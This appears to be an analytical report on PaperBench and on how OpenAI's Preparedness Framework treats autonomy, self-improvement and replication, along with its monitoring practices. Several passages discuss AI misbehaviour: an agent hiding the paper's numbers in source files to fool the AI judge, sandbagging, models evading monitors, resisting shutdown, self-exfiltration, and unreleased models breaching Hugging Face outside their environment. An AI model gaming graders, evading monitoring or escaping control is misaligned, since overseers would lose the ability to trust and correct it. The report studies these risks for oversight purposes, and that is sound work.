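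For estimating how well a model would do on other papers, PaperBench's sample size is closer to its 20 papers than to its 8,316 requirements. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that 20 papers is a small number, but pointed to the thousands of requirements as a reason not to focus on it. The requirements within a paper are closely related, however, so an agent that misunderstands the method, or whose script crashes at the start, can fail hundreds of them at once. The papers also count equally in the final average, although one has 1,963 requirements and another has only 69.

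### The AI judge and its accuracy

Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues had a language model do it. For each item, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files, and decides whether the submission passes. If the repository is too long for the model to read at once, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ones. Grading a submission cost about $66 with o3-mini as the judge. Starace and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

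PaperBench tested the judge by comparing its decisions with human grades for partial replications of five papers. o3-mini's decisions matched the human grades on 83% of items, and its F1 score was also 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of items deserving a pass that it passed. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The larger o1 scored only slightly higher than o3-mini, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper.

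An error in about one of every six decisions is tolerable if the errors cancel out, but they may not. Suppose the judge failed 17% of the items that should pass and passed 17% of those that should fail. A submission that should score 20% would then score about 30%, because it has many more items that could be wrongly passed than wrongly failed. The actual judge can't have been this lenient with the weakest submissions, since o3-mini as an agent scored only 5.1% on code development items. It may be more lenient with code that is wrong but looks plausible, which better models are more likely to write.

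The judge was also least reliable at grading code development, where agents earned most of their credit. Its F1 score was 0.72 there, compared with 0.82 for execution and 0.94 for matching results. This is understandable, as comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct without running it.

Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, and they could not rule out loopholes. For example, when the judge checks whether results match, it reads the script and its output but not the rest of the source code, so an agent might be able to hide the paper's numbers in a source file and have the script print them. The agent would still lose credit on the items that require working code. The agents in the original experiments scored almost nothing for matching results, so there is no sign that they did this. But the risk grows as models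 get better at finding weaknesses in their tests.

### The code-only version

Starace and colleagues estimated that a full run of PaperBench, with o1 working for 12 hours on each paper, cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, plus about $1,300 for grading. To lower these costs, they released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the code and grades only the code development items. The agent does not need a GPU, grading costs about $10 per paper, and the cost of running the agent should fall by about half.

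o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. The scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, which means that o1's results on Code-Dev explained less than a quarter of the variation in its results on the full test. An agent that writes good code for a paper may still fail to get the experiments running. The cheaper version also depends entirely on the judgments that the AI judge makes least reliably, so it is suitable for a rough first look but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

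Its low cost has still made it attractive to other researchers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), a study of ways to represent the knowledge in research papers, used a smaller set of Code-Dev papers and stopped the agents after an hour, on the grounds that agents in the original experiments improved little after that. This limit was reasonable for o1, but it would hide newer models' ability to work productively for much longer.

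### What the first models could do

Starace and colleagues gave six models up to 12 hours for each paper and ran each model three times. In their simple scaffold, the agent could use its tools until it decided it had finished. Most models stopped early, claiming that they were done or had met a problem they could not solve. A second, "iterative" scaffold removed the option to stop and told the model to take only the next step each time.

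| Model | Simple scaffold | Iterative scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

These models are now old and their scores are only of historical interest, but the effect of the scaffold is still instructive. Changing it raised o1's score by 11 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 5, so either model could come out ahead. Starace and colleagues thought that the iterative scaffold's prompts happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models, and that Claude might have won if the only change had been to stop it from finishing early.

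With the iterative scaffold, o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for code development, 4.5% for execution and nothing for matching results. Most of its overall score therefore came from code that the judge thought was correct rather than from successful experiments. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the testers allowed 12 hours. This is very short for experiments that often involve training models, which suggests the agents had prepared only a small part of the work to run.

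### Eight people and four papers

The human baseline comes from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked on four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each, and were assigned the papers they felt most confident about. Starace and colleagues graded the attempts after a week and let only the best attempt at each paper continue. The participants worked part-time, for up to four weeks in all.

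On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. o1 averaged 26.6% on the same papers. This comparison leaves out the fourth paper because the human attempt ended at 24 hours.

o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a great deal of code in the first hour while the people were presumably still reading, but its score then hardly rose, and the people overtook it after about a day of work. Over all 20 papers, giving o1 36 hours in place of 12 raised its average only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The people also got much further with the experiments. They earned 20.4% of the credit for execution and 8.9% for matching results, though these figures cover only three papers.

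The 41.4% is an unreliable standard for later models to beat, because it depends on just three attempts, the best of three for each paper. o1's score is an average, whereas the human score reflects an expert's good result rather than a typical one. The participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the score is a baseline for experts with AI assistance. The 48 hours include time when a participant's computer was running experiments unattended.

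Experts with a strong incentive and more time would probably have scored higher. But nobody has shown that 100% is attainable, and Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy. The practical maximum may therefore be well below 100%, as it seems to have been for the multiple-choice interview questions.

### Why o3 scored below o4-mini

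In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported PaperBench scores of 24% for o4-mini, 23% for o1 and 18% for o3. This order is surprising because o3 was the larger and generally stronger model, and it had beaten o4-mini on OpenAI's pull requests and in METR's measurements. OpenAI did not explain the result.

Chance is part of the explanation, though probably not all of it. In the original experiments, o1's three runs through the 20 papers averaged 26.3%, 24.4% and 22.5%. A one-point lead for o4-mini over o1 is well within that range, so it isn't meaningful. A six-point gap between o4-mini and o3 would be unusual if their scores vary as o1's did. Scores on a single paper can vary far more. On a paper about statistical inference, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts under identical conditions.

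The scaffold is a more likely cause. OpenAI did not say which scaffold it used, but o1 scored 23%, close to its earlier 24.4% with the iterative scaffold and far from its 13.2% with the simple one. If OpenAI used something like the iterative scaffold, the prompts predated o3 and may not have suited it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that a capable model can do worse with prompts adjusted for other models.

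How a model spends its time could also affect its score. The score for a paper rises fastest if the agent writes plausible code for every part of it. An agent that spends hours getting one experiment to work may score lower, although in real research one working experiment is more useful than a dozen untested ones. There is no published evidence that o3 focused on single experiments in this way.

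Whatever the cause, o3's score of 18% was weak evidence that the model was bad at replicating research. OpenAI relied partly on low scores like this one to place o3 below High, so it should at least have explained why a weaker model did better.

### PaperBench-10

By November 2025, OpenAI was using PaperBench-10, a subset of ten of the original 20 papers, each requiring less than 10 gigabytes of external data. The smaller set saves time and money, but it doubles the weight of each paper, so a 20-point change on one paper moves the overall score by two points instead of one. The scores are not comparable with those on all 20 papers, because the ten may be easier or harder than average.

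At first GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the best score of any OpenAI model. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had come within one percentage point of it, which is effectively a tie on ten papers. A week later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2-Codex had beaten both. OpenAI ranked these models in its commentary but did not give their percentages. It tested GPT-5.2-Codex at a higher reasoning setting than it had described for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so some of the improvement may have come from the setting if OpenAI did not also retest the older models.

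The latest known PaperBench score from OpenAI is GPT-5.2-Codex's, from December 18, 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for AI self-improvement with Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but no longer with PaperBench. It gave no reason for dropping PaperBench, which it had never called saturated. As of October 2026, there is no known PaperBench score for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 models or GPT-6 Astra, and the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to what these models could do.

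Contamination alone is unlikely to explain the decision, because OpenAI kept MLE-bench, whose competitions have been public for longer. Cost and grading may have played a part. Monorepo-Bench is graded with unit tests and MLE-bench with fixed medal cutoffs, while PaperBench depends on thousands of decisions by an AI judge that is wrong about one time in six.

### Published papers and published rubrics

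The original code for nearly all the papers is online, so a model may have learned parts of it in training. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but they expected the problem to grow. They also noted that this code often omits some of the experiments and lacks the script that PaperBench requires, so remembering it would help less than remembering a short bug fix does in SWE-bench.

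The rubrics may be the more serious problem, because PaperBench depends on the agent not knowing what the judge will check. OpenAI published them with the test in April 2025, so a later model trained on them could learn which details earn credit and ignore the rest. OpenAI also kept a separate set of papers for internal use. If the two sets are equally difficult, comparing a model's scores on them would be a simple way to detect contamination, but OpenAI's system cards describe only the public papers.

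The original PaperBench allowed browsing, but OpenAI ran its 2025 tests without it so the models could not look up the answers. This may have lowered the scores somewhat, as with the pull-request tests.

### Replication and original research

PaperBench was one of several tests of research skills, which differ in the parts of the work they leave to the agent. In CORE-Bench, an earlier test, the agent has the authors' code and only needs to get it to run. In RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, the agent has to find its own solution, but on most of them it can run a scoring function to check its progress. A PaperBench agent has a paper that explains which method to use, which experiments to run and what the results should be, but it has neither the code nor a score to guide it.

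Agents get a great deal of help in PaperBench. Starace and colleagues selected papers that contained enough detail to replicate, then asked the papers' authors to fill in the gaps. As with the pull requests, somebody has already decided what to do and shown that it works. An agent that replicated all 20 papers perfectly would be a very capable engineer, but it would not have shown that it could choose a promising question or recognize a dead end.

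Starace and colleagues nevertheless argued that a high score would indicate that an agent can handle open-ended research tasks. The argument is more convincing for the execution and result items than for the overall score, because an agent can earn much of the total by writing code that never produces a result.

OpenAI has since made claims about work of similar length outside any benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Starace and colleagues thought an expert would need about that long to replicate one of the PaperBench papers, but without a PaperBench score, the system can't be compared with the people who spent 48 hours on the same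 kind of task.

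## How the 2025 framework divided model autonomy into three

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which divided model autonomy into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI measures the capability for every covered release and requires safeguards when it passes set thresholds. Long-range autonomy and ARA became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not have to measure before a release.

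### The five criteria

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model (an account of who or what causes the harm, and how) in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
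- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Measurability differs from the other four criteria because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A risk that fails it one year could meet it the next if someone writes a better test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards.

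OpenAI drew on other companies' policies for parts of version 2. It credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one influence on the criteria and notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The criteria also led OpenAI to remove persuasion from the framework and move nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories.

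### The three successors to model autonomy

The definitions below closely paraphrase version 2.

| Category | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | The ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that increases its own capability | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy | The ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, without human direction, that is sufficient to realize a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary | Research |
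| ARA | The ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm, without also using capabilities from the Tracked Categories | Research |

ARA includes cases in which someone instructs the model to do these things and cases in which it does them on its own initiative.

Most of the beta framework's autonomy definitions have recognizable successors in the 2025 framework. ARA covers acquiring resources, which had been part of the Medium level, and surviving at a profit, which had been part of Critical. Autonomous research moved to AI self-improvement, with new thresholds.

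None of the three definitions includes self-exfiltration, however. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it still counted under cybersecurity. He is probably right, because OpenAI's description of High cybersecurity risk includes models that get around its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or its monitoring. But self-exfiltration alone may no longer be enough to make a model Critical, as it was in the beta. In version 2, Critical cybersecurity requires a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A model that could escape only because of one weakness in OpenAI's own defenses might not qualify.

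### What each status requires

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI maintains a threat model, which its Safety Advisory Group must approve, and sets a High and a Critical threshold. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. Covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. OpenAI also publishes its test results for each Tracked Category when it makes a major release.

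A High rating generally requires safeguards before deployment and, during development, security controls that protect the model's weights from theft. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. The list of requirements for AI self-improvement is shorter than the one for cybersecurity. For a High rating in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls. For a Critical rating, it has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

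OpenAI's duties for a Research Category are much looser. It commits to developing the threat models, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". It reviews each category periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence justifies changing the company's practices or the framework. The framework sets no threshold for these categories, requires no test before a release and gives no deadline for developing one.

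Version 2 gives a "potential response" for each Research Category. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category. In that report, OpenAI would have to show that a model acting against its developers' intentions could not cause severe harm. For ARA, the only potential response is to make it a Tracked Category. OpenAI does not say what result would lead it to do this, so if a model proved very good at copying itself, OpenAI would have to revise its policy before any safeguard specific to replication became mandatory.

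OpenAI may still need to measure autonomy to meet its other obligations. One argument it allows in a misalignment report is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and that argument is weak without good tests of what the model can do on its own.

### OpenAI's reasons for the division

OpenAI explains the division in one paragraph of version 2. It separated self-improvement because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It also said that self-improvement requires different tests from long-range autonomy and ARA. It judged that those two might become Tracked Categories in the future, but that their threat models were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny such categories receive.

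This explanation does not cover every criterion for every category. The table gives one reasonable way to fill in the rest, based on the definitions and on the tests that existed in April 2025.

| Criterion | AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. New capabilities could appear faster than people can check them. | Yes. The model carries out a threat that OpenAI has already described. | Partly. Copies could spread and pay for crimes, but the route to mass harm is vague. |
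| Measurable | Partly. Research tasks are safe to test but are only proxies for faster research. | Partly. Long tasks are testable, but real attacks on unsuspecting people are not. | Partly. Separate steps are testable, but survival outside a laboratory is not. |
| Severe | Yes, indirectly. | Yes, if the attack is severe. | Yes, by definition. |
| Net new | Yes. | Yes, if attacks become cheaper or larger. | Yes. Computer worms could copy themselves in 2021 but could not earn a living. |
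| Instantaneous or irremediable | Potentially. | It depends on the attack. | Potentially, since the copies resist shutdown. |

Severity and novelty do not separate the three very well. If anything, AI self-improvement has the least direct connection to severe harm. OpenAI describes the risk at High as self-improvement that may be starting to accelerate, which does not yet harm anyone, and says it needs to have made progress on safety and security by then. ARA is also arguably at least as irremediable as self-improvement, because a program that resists shutdown while running on machines in many countries is hard to remove.

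The remaining issues are measurability and doubts about the threat model for ARA. They are related because testers cannot choose a good proxy until they know which sequence of actions would cause harm. That sequence might include renting servers, deceiving a bank or hiding from investigators. With a threat model, testers could identify which of these abilities matters most and how good a model would have to be at it.

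OpenAI seems to have applied its measurability criterion leniently to self-improvement. A score could badly understate a model's ability, as o3-mini's zero on the pull-request test suggested. None of the tests measured how much faster OpenAI's researchers worked with a model's help. If "closely track" means that a higher score reliably indicates a greater risk, self-improvement met the criterion only loosely.

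Even so, self-improvement was easier to measure than replication. OpenAI can give a model to its own staff and watch how quickly they work, and the measurement itself does no harm. For replication, testers can check whether a model is able to rent a server or install a copy of itself on a machine they control, but they cannot responsibly release it to find out whether its copies survive while people try to delete them. This difference may not have been large enough to justify such different obligations.

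Better tests might not have kept long-range autonomy out of the Research Categories. OpenAI also uses these categories for capabilities that cause no direct risk but could undermine safeguards against the tracked risks. This describes long-range autonomy quite well, because a model that can work alone for a week does no severe harm unless it can also do some harmful task. Measurability therefore mattered more in the decision about ARA than in the decision about long-range autonomy.

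### What the definition of ARA leaves out

A model has ARA only if it can cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If it breaks into a company's servers to run copies of itself, the break-in uses a cybersecurity capability, so the resulting harm does not count toward ARA. Harm from a copy that designs a biological weapon or does AI research to make itself more capable does not count either.

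A model that paid for its servers by defrauding people could still meet the definition. Fraud depends on persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in the same revision. However, a model that earned its money honestly, rented servers and kept copying itself against its developer's wishes would not meet the definition, which requires illegal activities that add up to severe harm. Under the beta, such a model would have been Critical.

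The clause is clearly meant to avoid rating the same harm twice. If a model is dangerous because it can hack, and its hacking ability reaches High, OpenAI already has to apply its cybersecurity safeguards, so a second rating would add little.

Suppose instead that a model can break into poorly protected home computers but not the "reasonably hardened" targets in the High threshold. It copies itself to a hundred thousand of these computers and steals from their owners. Its hacking may be too weak for a High cybersecurity rating, but a literal reading of the clause also rules out ARA because the model used hacking. OpenAI could close this gap by reading the clause as excluding only abilities that have reached High in another category, though the wording is ambiguous. The gap matters because a model trying to survive outside its developer's control would probably use whatever abilities it had,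 including mediocre ones.

### The removal of Low and Medium

OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions, which is a fair description of how the beta worked. For example, raising o3-mini to Medium for autonomy did not require the company to do anything differently.

Mowshowitz accepted that the lower levels could be seen as serving no function, since any decent model would by then be at least Medium. He was still sorry to lose them, because they had helped people think about how far a model was from danger. He had rated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.8 for autonomy, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He also missed the clear chart of ratings that the four levels had allowed.

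His complaint is stronger for the successors to model autonomy than for most of the framework. Long-range autonomy and ARA now have no levels at all. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI can say only that a model is below High, whether the model can barely write a program or narrowly misses the threshold. Readers can see the difference in the system cards' test scores, but OpenAI has changed the tests so often that few of them cover more than a handful of models. A Medium rating was crude, but it at least showed the public that OpenAI thought a model's autonomy had increased.

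### Mowshowitz's objection and the case for OpenAI

Mowshowitz agreed that it made sense to treat long-range autonomy and replication as distinct threats, but he objected to their lower status. He wrote that autonomy was "emerging rapidly", and he cited RepliBench, a new test of replication skills published that week, as evidence that models were already close to replicating on their own. He thought OpenAI was clearly wrong to call these risks too immature to track.

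Mowshowitz also objected to the criteria more generally. Under version 2, OpenAI prepares for a danger once it can describe how the danger would unfold. He thought this approach was doomed, especially for autonomy, because a sufficiently capable system may find a route that nobody has described. The beta had treated "unknown unknowns" as something to watch for in their own right. In his reading of version 2, OpenAI would instead revise the framework once an unknown danger became known, which may be too late for a risk that is hard to reverse.

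A broad category such as model autonomy gave some protection against this problem. A model that became much better at acting on its own would have received a higher rating even if nobody could say exactly what harm it would do. But this protection was limited because the beta's High level covered only machine learning research.

In OpenAI's defense, customers pay for agents that can work for hours without supervision, and most of that work is harmless. If a general measure of autonomy had triggered safeguards, it might have restricted ordinary coding agents while revealing little about which models were dangerous. OpenAI would then have faced pressure to raise the threshold each time a harmless product reached it. It is easier to specify safeguards for a model that is skilled at hacking or can help people make weapons, and a dangerous autonomous model will often have one of those abilities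 too.

Events in 2026 partly support this view. The first model that OpenAI designated Critical reached that level in cybersecurity, and the incident that most changed the company's practices was a breach of Hugging Face's systems by unreleased OpenAI models. The harm came through a capability that OpenAI was already tracking. But the breach also supports Mowshowitz's position, because it was alarming that the models acted outside their assigned environment, and version 2 has no threshold for that.

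Mowshowitz noticed a related inconsistency in the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that several of the tracked capabilities could be dangerous in a misaligned model, but it specifically requires safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity. A model rated High for self-improvement would need better security against theft, but not safeguards against misalignment. The potential response for long-range autonomy could provide them, since it applies to a model that is High in any Tracked Category, but only if OpenAI first concluded that the model had long-range autonomy, which it does not have to test for.

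### Poor measurement and the chance of a missed danger

The measurability criterion makes some sense as a rule about thresholds. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to act when it does is hard to keep and impossible for outsiders to check. A bad test can also be worse than no test if people treat a low score as proof of safety.

Being unable to measure a risk well does not justify taking fewer precautions against it. Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale and that testers estimate a model to be at 60. If their estimate has a standard error of 10, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model is already above 100 is about 1 in 30,000. If the same estimate has a standard error of 40, the chance is about 16%.

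OpenAI accepts this reasoning in other parts of its work. One of its potential responses to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the law, states that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty can therefore lead to more safeguards within a Tracked Category, but OpenAI requires none for ARA because the threat is uncertain.

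An incomplete test can also be useful. According to the same document, failing some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, even though passing them does not prove that a model has it. If testers have drawn out a model's full ability and it still cannot rent a server or keep a copy of itself running on a machine set up for the purpose, it is unlikely to survive when people are trying to delete it. OpenAI could have required tests like these before each release and treated ARA as a possibility once a model passed them.

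The drawback is that models would eventually pass, as they did with the interview questions, and OpenAI would then have to impose safeguards on models that might be harmless or find better evidence. But that would give the company a reason to develop the evidence by a particular time, whereas ARA could remain immature indefinitely as a Research Category without delaying a release. Because ARA was hard to measure, OpenAI had good reason to use a different kind of threshold, such as a rule-out test, but not to go without one.

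### Autonomy in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has since brought much of the old category back together in a document separate from the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which appears to date from May 2026. It explains how OpenAI complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its risk categories is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

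OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers according to a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive, and its potential to take unauthorized actions. At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. At Tier 2, it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include a model acquiring resources and expanding its capacity while people actively try to stop it.

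These tiers include harms that the definition of ARA leaves out. Loss of control covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and makes no exception for theft by hacking. The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The tiers are still too vague to replace a Tracked Category. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. They also combine abilities that may not develop together. A model that worked as well as an expert but was bad at hiding its actions would meet half of Tier 2's description, and it is unclear where OpenAI would place it. The beta's single autonomy scale had a similar fault.

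The *Frontier Governance Framework* did not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to use and develop the older policy for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

### Revision of the framework since August 2026

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "will evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that builds on it. Free Press Journal, drawing on an Axios interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the rewrite as already under way. Two weeks later, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its announcement still linked to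 the April 2025 version of the framework.

As of November 30, 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published version 3 of the framework. As far as the public record shows, AI self-improvement is therefore still a Tracked Category, and long-range autonomy and ARA are still Research Categories.

However, OpenAI has changed some practices that bear on autonomy. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within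 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the monitored activity requires.

These rules apply because a model is generally capable and has access to tools. OpenAI does not first have to show that the model has long-range autonomy or could replicate, so the rules avoid the measurement problem that kept both capabilities out of the Tracked Categories. That makes them a sensible response to the risk. But so far they are not part of the framework, and a company can relax its internal practices more easily than a published commitment.

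There is also some doubt about who is doing the research that the Research Categories are supposed to receive. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's more recent publications on risk deal with other matters. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, is organized by stage, from research through internal use to public release, and covers sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposed shared standards for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they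 can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Such a standard could cover autonomous action without a separate category for it, but it is still only a proposal to other companies and does not change the status of any of the three categories.

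## How an AI self-improvement rating is decided

OpenAI decides a model's AI self-improvement rating by running automated tests, then judging from the results and any other evidence whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, High or Critical. The thresholds mostly concern how much a model speeds up research, but the tests measure how well it performs particular tasks. OpenAI must therefore infer the effect on research speed from task scores, which is the hardest part of the process.

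### The High and Critical thresholds

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

A model reaches Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough. The "leading indicator" is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. This is close to the 19 weeks between the releases of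 o1 on December 5, 2024, and o3 on April 16, 2025, although release dates also depend on business decisions.

The lagging indicator would come very late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of research would produce 15 months of progress, or about three generations of models. If OpenAI waited to confirm that the pace had lasted, it would make this progress before applying the safeguards that a Critical rating requires. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had a good test for a superhuman research scientist.

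High is a much lower standard than Critical. If each researcher's assistant got as much done as the researcher, the total labor would double. Research would probably become less than twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power, which an extra engineer does not add. The framework has no level between High and Critical, which requires a fivefold acceleration.

The beta framework defined High by whether a model could do open-ended, novel machine learning tasks, while version 2 defines it by the model's effect on researchers. Neither definition is stricter in every case. A model that completed a novel task in one attempt out of ten might have qualified under the beta, but it would be too unreliable to be a good assistant. A model that reliably did all the routine engineering could reach High under version 2 by saving every researcher a great deal of time, even if it did nothing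 novel.

The new definition of Critical looks more demanding than the beta's. The beta required only that a model could conduct AI research fully autonomously, so a system that worked unaided at the level of an average scientist would have qualified. Under a literal reading of version 2, that system would be Critical only if it also caused a fivefold acceleration, which might happen if OpenAI could afford to run enough copies.

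A fixed 2024 baseline keeps the standard from rising as researchers get used to better tools. But the comparison becomes harder every year, as OpenAI hires people who did not work there in 2024 and takes on projects that nobody would have attempted then.

### From test scores to a decision

Under OpenAI's procedure, a rating takes four steps:

1. Testers run "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of skills that approximate the dangerous capability. They use the model's highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version that almost never refuses a task on safety grounds. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
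2. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

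The indicative thresholds do not determine the rating. If a model stays below all of them, the group may recommend no further action. If it exceeds some of them, the group still has to consider how good the tests are and what other evidence exists.

The group's role is only advisory. The leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". This makes clear who is responsible, but gives the final decision to people who also have commercial reasons to release a model. The board is the main internal check on them. It can intervene, but decisions do not require its approval.

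OpenAI says it wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed cases). Nobody can yet measure recall for self-improvement, because no OpenAI model is known to have reached High in this category and so there is no confirmed case to check the tests against.

### Whether the indicative thresholds are public

Version 2 gives no numbers for the indicative thresholds, but OpenAI has since published some for biology. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the threshold on a test of repairing laboratory procedures is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra exceeded three of the four biological thresholds for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

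In its written results, OpenAI mentions an indicative threshold for only one of the five self-improvement tests and does not give its value. That test measures whether a model can find and fix 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as below the threshold for High.

Astra's score equals 32 bugs out of 41, so if OpenAI counted one attempt at each bug, the threshold must be at least 33 bugs, or 80.5%. Astra may have missed it by only one bug, or by as many as nine if OpenAI requires a perfect score. With only 41 bugs, random variation in which bugs were chosen is enough alone to give the score a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or between two and three bugs.

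OpenAI publishes its thresholds for biology but not for AI self-improvement, which makes it harder to judge how close Astra is to High. OpenAI could argue that publishing a threshold would give a model a target to stay under, but that would also be true in biology.

### The tests in each system card

The table lists the tests that several of OpenAI's system cards are known to include. OpenAI used these tests to rate model autonomy before April 2025 and has used them to rate AI self-improvement since then.

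| Date | Model | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, computer tasks such as setting up a server |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, computer tasks, MLE-bench, OpenAI PRs |
| April 2025 | o3 | Interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs, SWE-Lancer, PaperBench |
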